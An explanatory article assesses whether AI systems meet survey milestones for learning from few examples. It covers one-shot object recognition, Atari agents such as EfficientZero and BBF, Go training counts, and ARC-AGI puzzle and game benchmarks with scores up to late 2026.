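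Forecasters on the website Metaculus are predicting the best one-shot accuracy on miniImageNet as of 14 December 2026, counting only models that had no extra training data. In a copy of the page from about 13 September 2024, dated by the news stories beside it, the median forecast from 35 forecasters was 91.0%, with the middle half of the probability between 89.0% and 93.7%. Some methods score better than those in the table by looking at all the unlabelled test pictures together, so the forecast may not be far too high. Miao and colleagues' result might not count, because although they trained their network only on the permitted photographs, their depth maps came from Depth Anything V2, a model trained on a much larger collection.

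### Why one example can be enough

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, gave an account of what makes an embedding good for learning from one example with the nearest-prototype rule. They tested a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes on pairs of classes from 1,000 others, such as the coati and the numbat. With one picture of each class, the rule was right 92.0% of the time, and with five, 98.6%. With an untrained network or raw pixels, accuracy was only about 50% to 65%.

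In their account, the embeddings of all possible pictures of a concept form a cloud of points. Two clouds, a and b, have centres and average radii R_a and R_b, and the learner estimates each centre from m examples. The error rate on pictures of a is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + O_b/m + O_a)

Four properties of the clouds enter the formula:

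- S, the signal, is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a². Clouds that are far apart for their size are easy to separate.
- The term with R_b²/R_a² is a bias. If a is the more spread-out cloud, the rule tends to assign its pictures to b.
- D is the number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially.
- O_a and O_b measure how far each cloud stretches along the line between the centres, which is where variation does the most harm.

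Surprisingly, a larger D helps. A single example may lie well away from its cloud's centre, so a new picture's distance from that example depends partly on chance. When the variation is spread over many directions, these chance differences tend to average out. Suppose the clouds are equally large, they don't stretch towards each other, and S is 0.5. With one example and 16 directions, the ratio is 1 and the error rate is about 16%. With one example and 64 directions, the ratio is 2 and the error rate is about 2%. Four examples with 16 directions would also give a ratio of 2, so in this simplified case quadrupling the number of directions helps as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

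More examples reduce every source of error in the formula except O_a, so the nearest-prototype rule never becomes perfect where clouds stretch towards each other. The bias can also be severe. When distinguishing between two flowers, the rule recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

The formula predicted the measured error rates well, both for networks and for recordings from macaque monkeys. Using recordings from 168 neurons in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a brain area that represents objects, the rule separated pairs of 64 artificial objects with 84% accuracy after five examples. The same rule reached 80% with AlexNet, an older network, and 93% with a newer one. Despite this similar overall accuracy, the number of directions rises in the early layers of networks and falls later, while in the monkeys' visual system it falls first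 and then rises. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, used brain scans of people and found another difference. Areas of the human visual cortex that support more accurate classification do so because the centres are farther apart, whereas in most network layers the main cause is a larger number of directions.

The 92% figure is for a choice between two concepts, where guessing gives 50%. If a system could tell the correct class from each of four others with 92% accuracy, and those comparisons were independent, it would choose correctly among all five about 72% of the time (0.92⁴), which is in the range of the better miniImageNet results. Recognising a platypus in a nature photograph means ruling out far more than four alternatives.

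### When a model has already seen the web

Since 2021, researchers have often started from embeddings trained on far larger collections. OpenAI's CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained together on batches of pictures with captions. Training adjusts the connections so that each picture's embedding lies near that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions. The DINO family, which Caron and colleagues at Meta began in 2021, uses no captions or labels. A "student" network receives one crop or altered version of a picture and learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives another. The teacher's connections are a running average of the student's earlier ones.

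These embeddings greatly reduce the number of labelled pictures needed to adapt a network to a new task. In *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a network with CLIP-style pretraining on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned pictures, labelled 66% of ImageNet photographs correctly after receiving 1% of the ImageNet labels, or about a dozen per class instead of about 1,200. Many researchers now use the embedding unchanged. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) adds a small classifier to ready-made networks and runs 5-way 1-shot tests on 17 collections of images. On average, this approach does about as well as methods that adjust the network more extensively.

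Yet CLIP can also do much of this task with no examples. It embeds the names of the classes and picks the one nearest to the picture. According to *Revisiting Few-Shot Learning from a Causal Perspective* (2022), a basic version chose the right name for 60% of ImageNet photographs, and a version with a stronger image network for 69%. For aircraft types, which appear less often in captions, the basic version was right only 16% of the time. If such a system recognises a platypus after one example, the example may have contributed almost nothing. To measure its contribution, an experimenter would have to subtract the accuracy the system reaches without it. Even then, the example might only help the system retrieve something it had learned from thousands of earlier pictures.

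The same problem affects tests that were sound when researchers designed them. Sorscher and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 labelled classes that included neither coatis nor numbats. They also report high accuracy for CLIP on these animals, but CLIP's training pictures came from the internet and probably included both.

Removing every platypus picture from a collection of billions is difficult, because many will have captions that don't mention the animal. The survey question doesn't mention text, but a model could also read that a platypus has a duck-like bill and a flat tail, and Sorscher and colleagues show that a verbal description can help to locate a new visual concept. People have the same kind of advantage. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* argues that concepts a person already has make new ones easier to learn, as when someone notices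 that a platypus looks a bit like other animals.

### People and models learning invented objects

Invented objects avoid most of these difficulties, since neither people nor networks can have seen them before. Michael Lee and James DiCarlo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used them for the most detailed comparison of people and networks on this kind of learning. Their preprint, *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, covers 1,932 models, and the published version, *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* (2023), covers 2,408.

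The experiment used 128 computer-generated three-dimensional shapes, grouped into 64 pairs. Each picture showed one shape in grey tones at a random size, position and angle, in front of an unrelated natural background. A participant saw the picture for about a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys to say which object it contained, and learned whether the answer was right. No picture appeared twice in a session, so every trial after the first tested whether the participant could recognise an object from a new view. Seventy people, recruited online and paid a bonus for each correct answer, did sessions of 100 trials. For each pair, 50 different people did one session.

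People had to guess on the first trial. On the second, after a single picture and its feedback, they were right 65% of the time. They reached 75% accuracy after about four examples, and 90% of their final accuracy of 87% after about six. Some shapes took longer to learn than others, and on the hardest tenth of the pairs people averaged only about 65% over the whole session.

Every model had a fixed part and a learning part. The fixed part was one layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which turned each picture into an embedding x. The learning part gave each key a set of weights w, chose the key with the higher total w·x, and after the feedback changed the weights by adding a multiple of x:

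w ← w + βx

Lee and DiCarlo tried seven rules for calculating β. In the preprint, they combined these with 276 layers from 19 networks to make 1,932 models. The choice of rule made almost no difference. In the published version, the choice of layer accounted for 99.8% of the variation in how closely the models resembled people, and layers near the end of a network usually did best. The miniImageNet results showed the same pattern for accuracy, and here it also holds for similarity to human learning.

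The best 1% of models came close to the human learning curves, with a typical error of eight percentage points, compared with about five if the experiment were repeated on people. They also tended to make more errors on the pairs that people found difficult. By the last trials, many were at least as accurate as people. The most accurate model averaged 88% over the whole session, compared with 82% for people, though five participants averaged 92%. But every model was less accurate than people on the first five trials, which the session averages don't show.

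A second experiment tested learning from one view. Participants practised with a single picture of each of two new objects, then tried to recognise versions of those pictures altered in nine ways, at four strengths. People were almost perfect when the researchers moved the object, rotated it within the picture, changed the contrast or replaced the background. The best models from the first experiment did worse than people when the researchers changed the object's size, blurred the picture, added noise or deleted some of the object's pixels.

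These results are good evidence of a human advantage over one family of models, but they don't apply to every network. The models' embeddings came from pretraining on ImageNet, a small dataset compared with CLIP's, and stayed fixed while the models learned. Lee and DiCarlo also gave each learning rule the largest step size guaranteed to be stable, rather than searching for the one that learned fastest from the first few pictures. Better step sizes or embeddings might close the gap. People saw the pictures only briefly, which made the task harder than looking at a platypus photograph for as long as one likes, but the researchers admitted only those who had passed a test with pictures of elephants and bears.

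### Whether the milestone has been met

No one has convincingly demonstrated the milestone as worded. The system must recognise a new object in real scenes as well as a typical person does, and each of the tests above leaves out part of that. miniImageNet uses real photographs of new classes, but with five options and usually no human score. Lee and DiCarlo measured human performance carefully, but on rendered shapes and with two options. The large multimodal models of 2026 can name a platypus in a nature photograph, but they have almost certainly learned from many platypus pictures.

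A fair test would use objects made or first photographed after the model's training ended. The model and a group of people would each see one picture of an object, then look for it in varied scenes, many of which don't contain it, and be scored on false alarms as well as misses. No such comparison with the leading models of 2026 appears to have been published. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) still described generalisation from limited data as an ability that AI had not fully replicated.

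The survey, however, asks only whether a leading laboratory could do the task within a year. By that standard, the milestone has probably been met for everyday kinds of object, such as an unfamiliar animal or tool. A network trained on only 1,000 classes could already distinguish most pairs of new classes after seeing one picture of each, and laboratories now have far better embeddings and can train them on far more varied scenes. The case is weaker for shapes unlike anything in the training pictures, because in the only careful comparison using such shapes, people learned faster than machines from the first few views.

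## Atari after minutes of play and Go after 50,000 games

In the tests described so far, someone else chose the learner's examples. A program that learns a game by trial and error has to collect its own, because what it sees next depends on what it does. This is called reinforcement learning, and the program is called an agent. The best-known early agent is the deep Q-network of 2015, which learned Frostbite so slowly. Grace and colleagues note in their Atari question that it beat professional game testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. Lake and colleagues credit it with human-level play on 29 of 49 games, or 59%. Their figure is higher because it uses the original paper's looser standard, which counted 75% of the tester's score as human-level.

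Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and most agents choose an action once every four frames, or 15 times a second. The usual test of sample efficiency, Atari 100k, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games.

| Budget | Decisions | Frames | Play time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey milestone | 18,000 | 72,000 | 20 minutes |
| Atari 100k | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Deep Q-network | 50 million | 200 million | About 925 hours |

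The 100,000 decisions roughly match the two hours of practice the professional testers had (*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The survey's budget is less than a fifth as large.

### Scoring an agent against a person

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and a reference human is 100%:

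score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (2021) reproduces the original figures for Pong, where a player's score is the points won minus the points lost. Random play averaged −20.7, the human tester 9.3 and the deep Q-network 18.9. The network's normalised score was therefore (18.9 + 20.7) / (9.3 + 20.7), or 132%.

The result depends on which human scores the network is compared with. A later set of reference scores, listed in *Atari-5* (2022), puts the human average at Pong at 14.6, which would lower the network's normalised score to 112%. In another game, Name This Game, the network scored 7,257 points, which beats the human score of 4,076 in the older table but not the 8,049 in the newer one. Its normalised score is 278% by the older table and 86% by the newer one. Neither table describes the novices in the survey question.

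### How agents came to need less play

The deep Q-network estimates a value, Q, for each action it could take on the current screen. Q is the number of points it can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards, with later points counting for less. After each decision it can compute a better-informed estimate to aim for:

target = r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Here r is the number of points just earned, and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. Suppose the network's estimate for a jump was 50, the jump earned 10 points, and the best action on the next screen has a value of 60. If γ is 0.9, the target is 64, and training raises the estimate from 50 toward 64. Each correction carries information about a reward back by only one decision, so the network needs many corrections before its estimate for a jump reflects points earned several seconds later.

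The network stored its experience and trained on random samples of it, using each frame about eight extra times on average, according to Lake and colleagues. (The later comparison of explanations covers whether replayed experience should count as data.) The network made only one training update for every four decisions. Later researchers raised this ratio of updates to decisions, called the replay ratio, so their networks learned more from the same play but needed more computing.

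Other researchers tried to save play by having the agent learn a model of the game. Kaiser and colleagues, who introduced Atari 100k, built SimPLe, which learns to predict the coming video frames from the current ones and the player's action. The agent can then practise in predicted games as well as real ones. SimPLe's median score across the games was 14.4%. At first it wasn't clear that the model deserved the credit. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) compares SimPLe with a retuned version of Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network that has no model of the game. With 100,000 decisions each, Rainbow's median was 20.4% and SimPLe's 10.2%. (SimPLe's figure is lower here probably because the human reference scores are different.)

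Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) made a much stronger case for models in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, which introduced an agent called EfficientZero. It builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that predicts internal states rather than pictures. One part of the network compresses the screen into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third identifies promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points will follow from a state.

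Before each move, the agent uses these parts to search a tree of possible futures. At each branching point it follows the action with the highest value of the following expression, which leaves out a factor that changes slowly:

Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to it, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. Suppose the search has tried one action 12 times and another 4 times, their values are 0.6 and 0.5, and P is 0.5 for both. The expression gives about 0.75 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the search tries the less explored action next. After a fixed number of tries, the action with the highest n(a) is usually a better choice than the one the network first rated most probable. Training then adjusts the network to give that action a higher probability from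 the start.

MuZero did poorly when Ye and colleagues trained it on little play, so they made three changes to produce EfficientZero. The most general change trains the agent to predict its own future internal state. MuZero's model learned only from rewards, value estimates and suggested actions, and many moves in a game earn no reward. EfficientZero's model also predicts the state that will follow an action. After the agent takes the action, the network converts the actual next screen into a state, and training moves the prediction closer to it. A state contains at least several hundred numbers, so every decision provides a detailed correction even when the score doesn't change.

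EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step, because the exact timing of a reward is hard to predict. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, for example, it is easy to predict that the player will lose the point but hard to predict on which frame. The last change is to recalculate the later part of old reward estimates with the current model. The stored rewards came from an earlier, worse version of the agent, so they understate what the current version could earn.

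Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, showed that an agent could reach a similar level without planning. Their agent, BBF, descends from the deep Q-network and uses a 15-layer network, with each layer four times the usual width. It makes eight updates per decision, 32 times the deep Q-network's rate. A network trained so often on so little play tends to fit its earliest experience too closely and then stop improving. To counter this, BBF partly resets its network every 40,000 updates, or about every five and a half minutes of play. It replaces the final layers with random settings and moves the earlier layers halfway towards random settings. It keeps the stored experience, so the network can relearn from all of it.

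After each reset, BBF also changes how it counts future rewards. At first it adds up the rewards from ten steps before relying on its own estimate of later ones, and it then shortens this to three steps. Using more steps spreads information about a reward faster but less accurately. Over the same period, BBF raises the discount factor γ from 0.97 to 0.997. A point earned 100 decisions later, or nearly seven seconds, counts for about 5% of an immediate one when γ is 0.97 and about 74% when it is 0.997.

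When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without the other changes, its performance collapsed. BBF also predicts its own future states, as EfficientZero does, and it did substantially worse without these predictions. Since EfficientZero plans and BBF doesn't, the features they share, self-prediction and heavy reuse of experience, explain their sample efficiency better than planning does.

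### Scores after two hours of play

EfficientZero had a mean score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% on Atari 100k. The deep Q-network had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much play. BBF's interquartile mean, the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters of all runs, was above 100%. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, EfficientZero beat the reference human on 14 of the 26 games, and BBF did so on 12.

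DreamerV3, another agent that learns a model, trains on imagined play inside the model. Each sequence lasts 15 steps, about one second of an Atari game. *NASDAQ* (2026) lists DreamerV3's scores beside those of its own agent, also called NASDAQ. The table below converts ten of the DreamerV3 scores, using the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

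| Game | DreamerV3 | NASDAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 13% | 14% |
| Amidar | 5% | 9% |
| Assault | 89% | 87% |
| Asterix | 10% | 13% |
| Bank Heist | 52% | 3% |
| Battle Zone | 52% | 7% |
| Boxing | 683% | 624% |
| Breakout | 29% | 53% |
| Chopper Command | 21% | 15% |
| Freeway | 0% | 44% |

DreamerV3's mean score over these ten games is 95% of human level, but its median is 25%. It beat the human only on Boxing, where the human scored just 12 points more than random play. A mean Atari score is therefore a poor measure of how many games an agent plays well, which is the subject of the survey question.

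In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended EfficientZero to tasks such as controlling simulated robots, where actions are continuous quantities instead of button presses. They also replaced the stored rewards in old experience with an average over the futures simulated during the search. Their agent did better than DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 Atari and simulated control tasks.

Some of the progress since then has been in training efficiency. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports more efficient training than two earlier model-learning agents, with about the same overall performance. Researchers also continue to try new kinds of model on the same benchmark. For example, the agent in *JEDI* (2026) predicts future states by diffusion, the noise-removal method that some models use to draw characters. DreamerV3 and NASDAQ each did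 better on five of the ten games above, so those games show no clear advance from the first to the second.

### People's first minutes

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, two of Lake's co-authors, informally tested themselves on Frostbite, a game on which the professional tester averaged 4,335 points. Each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then practised. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. On the human-normalised scale, their scores after about five minutes were roughly 81% and 94%. SimPLe and the retuned Rainbow both scored below 4% on this game after nearly two hours of play.

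The reported scores are limited evidence of how novices play, because each comes from a single session and the two players were researchers who chose the game to illustrate their argument. But in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded learning curves for a number of people on several Atari games and also found that people can play well within minutes.

Lake and colleagues attribute this to what players already know. When a polar bear first appears in Frostbite, a player assumes it is dangerous before losing a life to it. A player also sees a figure with a goal, surrounded by objects that might help or harm it, whereas the deep Q-network has to learn from rewards which patterns of pixels matter. People can also switch to a new goal at once, such as collecting as many fish as possible or finishing with the lowest score, but the network would need retraining.

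Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this explanation in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They redrew a simple game to make its contents look unfamiliar, without changing the underlying game, and people took far longer to finish it. General expectations mattered a great deal, such as expecting a screen to contain distinct objects and things that look alike to behave alike. People therefore learn an ordinary game quickly partly because its designer drew it to fit what people already expect.

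An agent can acquire some prior knowledge from other games. Lake and colleagues describe a program called Actor-Mimic, which was trained by watching expert networks play 13 Atari games for about 18.5 hours each. On new games, it then needed one or two million frames to reach scores that might otherwise have taken four or five million. Even one or two million frames is 5 to 9 hours of play, and Lake and colleagues had the impression that people reach the same scores in a few minutes.

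### Whether the 20-minute milestone has been met

EfficientZero's 14 wins in 26 games came from a test that differs in three ways from the survey's "50% of Atari games". The agent had 111 minutes of play instead of 20. Its opponent was a professional tester with about two hours of practice, whereas the survey specified a novice. The 26 games are also an easier selection. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 55 games and found the other 29 significantly harder, though they saw no sign that they had tuned BBF too closely to the benchmark's games. An agent that won 14 of the 26 would still need to win 14 of the other 29 to win half of all 55.

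A learning curve from Schwarzer and colleagues helps with the difference in time. They trained a version of BBF that uses less computation, with two updates per decision, and plotted its score throughout. By 50,000 decisions, or 56 minutes, it had overtaken the final scores of many recent agents, including DreamerV3. They recommend comparing agents after as few as 20,000 decisions, or 22 minutes, which is almost exactly the survey's allowance. But their curve shows an average relative to the professional tester, so it can't show on how many games the agent would beat a novice.

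No one appears to have published that count. Schwarzer and colleagues report that the version of BBF that uses less computation needs an hour on half of one data-centre graphics chip for 40,000 decisions. At that rate, one run of 18,000 decisions on each of the 55 games would take about 12 hours on a whole chip. The human half of the experiment would need novices to play all 55 games, and a decision about how much practice they get. If novices are scored in their first minute or two of a game, current agents may well win half the games. If novices are scored after 20 minutes of practice, the Frostbite trials suggest that the score to beat on some games could be close to the professional's.

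The milestone is plausible by the survey's test of feasibility, but less certain than recognising everyday objects from one photograph. By 2021 an agent could beat professionals on half the games in a benchmark after five and a half times the permitted play. The remaining step is to cut play by that factor while still beating novices on enough games. This is a modest step compared with the 500-fold reduction since the deep Q-network, but it has to work on the harder games too.

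Large pretrained models offer another way to learn games from little play, if we don't count the game knowledge they already have. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) describes agents written as computer code, which a language model repeatedly revises based on how the code played. On Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, these agents matched some standard agents with much less play. However, the researchers gave the language model high-level guidance in the code's comments, and its training data probably included text about all three games.

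Such reading doesn't by itself make a model good at playing. *AtariBench* (2026) tested models that take in both images and text on 30-second stretches of Atari games. Agents trained on the individual games ranked first on 14 of the 16 games where a comparison was possible. This compared skill, not sample efficiency, because the specialised agents had already trained on those games. ARC-AGI-3, discussed later, avoids the problem of prior reading by using newly invented games.

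### Go with a professional's number of games

The survey's Go question sets a much higher standard, which is to beat the best players using only about 50,000 games, probably Lee Sedol's lifetime total. According to Lake and colleagues, AlphaGo exceeded that number before playing any games itself, because it first learned from 28.4 million positions in 160,000 games between human experts. It then played 30 million games against itself, and its developers repeated that stage several times with stronger versions, for a total of 100 million games or more, at least 2,000 times Lee's number.

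According to Ye and colleagues, DeepMind's later program AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, 420 times the 50,000 estimated for Lee. They estimate that a professional can play about five games a day and would need 11,500 years to play as many as AlphaZero. At the same rate, 50,000 games would take about 27 years, so the estimate for Lee is reasonable for someone who has played since childhood.

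Like the ImageNet class sizes in the first section, these counts show how much data the programs were given, which may be more than they needed. DeepMind was trying to build the strongest possible player, and self-play needs only computing time, so the company had little reason to stop early. AlphaZero may have passed the level of the best human players well before its last game.

AlphaGo's human games averaged about 178 positions each, so 50,000 games of Go would supply nearly nine million positions. But each game ends in only one win or loss, so a program would have to learn which positions were good from 50,000 results. Search can add guidance, as it does in EfficientZero, by improving a rough judgement of a position. A program can also rotate and reflect the board to get eight versions of every position.

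The question also sets no limit on search. An Atari agent has to learn how the game responds to its actions, and its model may be wrong. A Go program can start with the rules, so it can simulate any continuation perfectly without playing a game. If it explores 1,000 positions before each move, 50,000 games would involve nearly nine billion simulated positions. The program could even play out whole games in its search, and its developers could count them as thinking rather than training. People imagine continuations too, though far fewer. Unless a judge limits the simulation, the limit of 50,000 games restricts very little. The question also leaves out what human players learn from teachers, books and other people's games.

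The Atari results suggest that a large reduction may be possible. EfficientZero needed 500 times less play than the deep Q-network to reach a similar score, and AlphaZero would need 420 times fewer games to meet the 50,000-game limit. But part of EfficientZero's saving came from learning a good model of the game, which a Go program gets from the rules. EfficientZero also had to match only an average score that includes weak results in many games, while the Go program would have to beat the world's best players at one game. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero trained under the limit, so their records don't show whether a program could do this.

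Lake and colleagues proposed the 50,000-game program as a goal in 2016, along with a test of flexibility. Skilled players can adapt when the board changes size or shape, or when the first player to capture a stone wins. Lake and colleagues expected AlphaGo to need reprogramming and retraining for many such variants. A program could meet the survey's condition on the standard board and still fail this test, because the survey limits the number of games but doesn't require the program to handle variants.

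## Abstract puzzles and unfamiliar games from a few examples

François Chollet, a French computer scientist, made the ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks the basis of a definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can obtain almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out weights and averages, each task contributes this much to a system's score:

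skill reached × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)

The difficulty of generalising measures how far a task goes beyond what the system met in training. Suppose two systems each start with two units of relevant knowledge and become equally good at the same task, but one needs two more units from practice and the other needs 18. The first scores five times as high, because it used four units in total and the other used 20. AlphaGo's hundred million games therefore lower its score, however well it plays.

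Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, puts the idea into practice with puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new input. The puzzles hold priors roughly constant by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, which limits the solver's experience.

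### One puzzle and three ways to solve it

In the simple puzzle below, letters stand for colours and dots for black squares.

```
          Pair 1       Pair 2       Pair 3       Test
Input     G G G . R    B . G G G    G G G . R    Y . G G G G
          G . G . .    . . G . G    G . . . .    . . G . . G
          G G G . .    . . G G G    G G G . .    . . G G G G

Output    G G G . R    B . G G G    G G G . R    ?
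          G R G . .    . . G B G    G . . . .
          G G G . .    . . G G G    G G G . .
```

After the first pair, the rule could be "colour the hole red" or "give the hole the colour of the lone square". The second pair rules out the first of these. In the third, the green shape has a gap and nothing changes, so the rule applies only to closed holes. The test has a larger hole and a new colour, and the correct answer colours both enclosed squares yellow. A random guess would almost certainly be wrong, because ten colours can fill a grid of 18 squares in 10^18 ways.

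The first successful programs searched for the rule directly. Their designers wrote a library of operations, such as "find the enclosed areas" and "fill with this colour", and the program tried combinations until one turned every example input into its output. With 100 operations, there are a million combinations of three but a trillion of six, so the search works only for short rules. It also fails if the library lacks a necessary operation. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles this way, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests.

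The second method, test-time training, adjusts a neural network's connections using the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. The program can hide the output of one pair and train the network to predict it from the others. Rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids produces more exercises, so three pairs, each in eight orientations and 20 recolourings, would give 480. This method scored 53.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024.

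The third method is to have a language model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The model can propose a rule, check it against each pair and try another if it fails, without changing its connections. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first models to do well on ARC-AGI-1 this way, and a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%. Language models that answer without such reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

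### From 3% to over 90% on harder puzzles

In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but often requires several steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure each was solvable, but a typical person can't necessarily solve all of them.

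The ARC Prize foundation scored the released version of o3 at 3.0% in May 2025. It reports that the best entry in that year's competition reached 24%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winning team combined test-time training with a large set of artificially generated puzzles. The foundation's leaderboard, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

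Much smaller systems also improved. In December 2026 the foundation announced that the team Fields Model had won that year's competition with 91.25%. According to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, its system used open-source AI and had no internet access. Program search without any neural network has made less progress. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report their own measurement of 13.33% on the public puzzles for a program that looks for the shortest rule that fits, using 30 seconds of ordinary computing per puzzle.

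### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games that nobody has played before. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a square. No one tells the player the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

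The foundation built 135 games and tested each on ten members of the public. It published 25 as demonstrations and scores commercial models on another 55 that it keeps unpublished. It says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people finished each one, though six or more finished many of them.

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, with the worse of the two middle results (the one with more actions) counting when their number is even, and a is the system's number. In the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, a completed level earns:

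S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An unfinished level earns zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so extra efficiency on easy levels doesn't make up for failing hard ones.

| Level | People's actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 (capped) | 1 | 1.15 |
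| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 4 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 50 | Unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 5.34 and the weights to 15, so this system scores 35.6% on the game, well below the 66.7% maximum for completing four levels. Because of the squaring, a system that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%. A middling score can therefore mean that a system learns everything slowly, or that it learns some games well and others not at all.

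The foundation stops a run when it uses five times as many actions as people on any level, so a completed level always earns at least 4% of its weight. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven per game. A system that completed only the first level of every seven-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 3.6%. The models available in March 2026 scored 0.50% or less, so they were either failing most of the introductory levels or using far more actions than people to complete them.

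The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which later scored 0.50%, scored 0.25% at release. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. At that time the human reference was the second-best of ten players, a harder standard than the median that the foundation adopted by April.

Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The foundation's standard harness lets every model carry forward notes it chooses to write. A second harness uses the context management that the model's provider designed. For OpenAI's models, this keeps their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December announcement,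 gives scores on the standard harness for three newer models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
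| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation's leaderboard doesn't list the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7%. Its figures for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon match those from runs with the providers' own tools, so the Fable 5.2 figure probably comes from such a run too.

With its provider's context management, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Opus 5's results fit this pattern, since it solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level.

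These scores count moves but not thinking, just as the survey's limit on Go games does not restrict search. Astra's run on the standard harness cost about $26,000 for the 55 games, roughly $475 each. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The models therefore use experience with the game efficiently, but they are expensive to run.

### Whether the early models could see the games

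The low scores of March 2026 might not have measured learning at all. Some commentators argued that language models failed because they had trouble reading long series of grids, and that their reasoning was much better than their scores suggested. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides some support for this view. It rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark after rescoring, cleared every level of all five. People also no longer had an advantage in the number of steps. However, some of the original logic is inherently spatial, so the text games may also have been easier in other ways.

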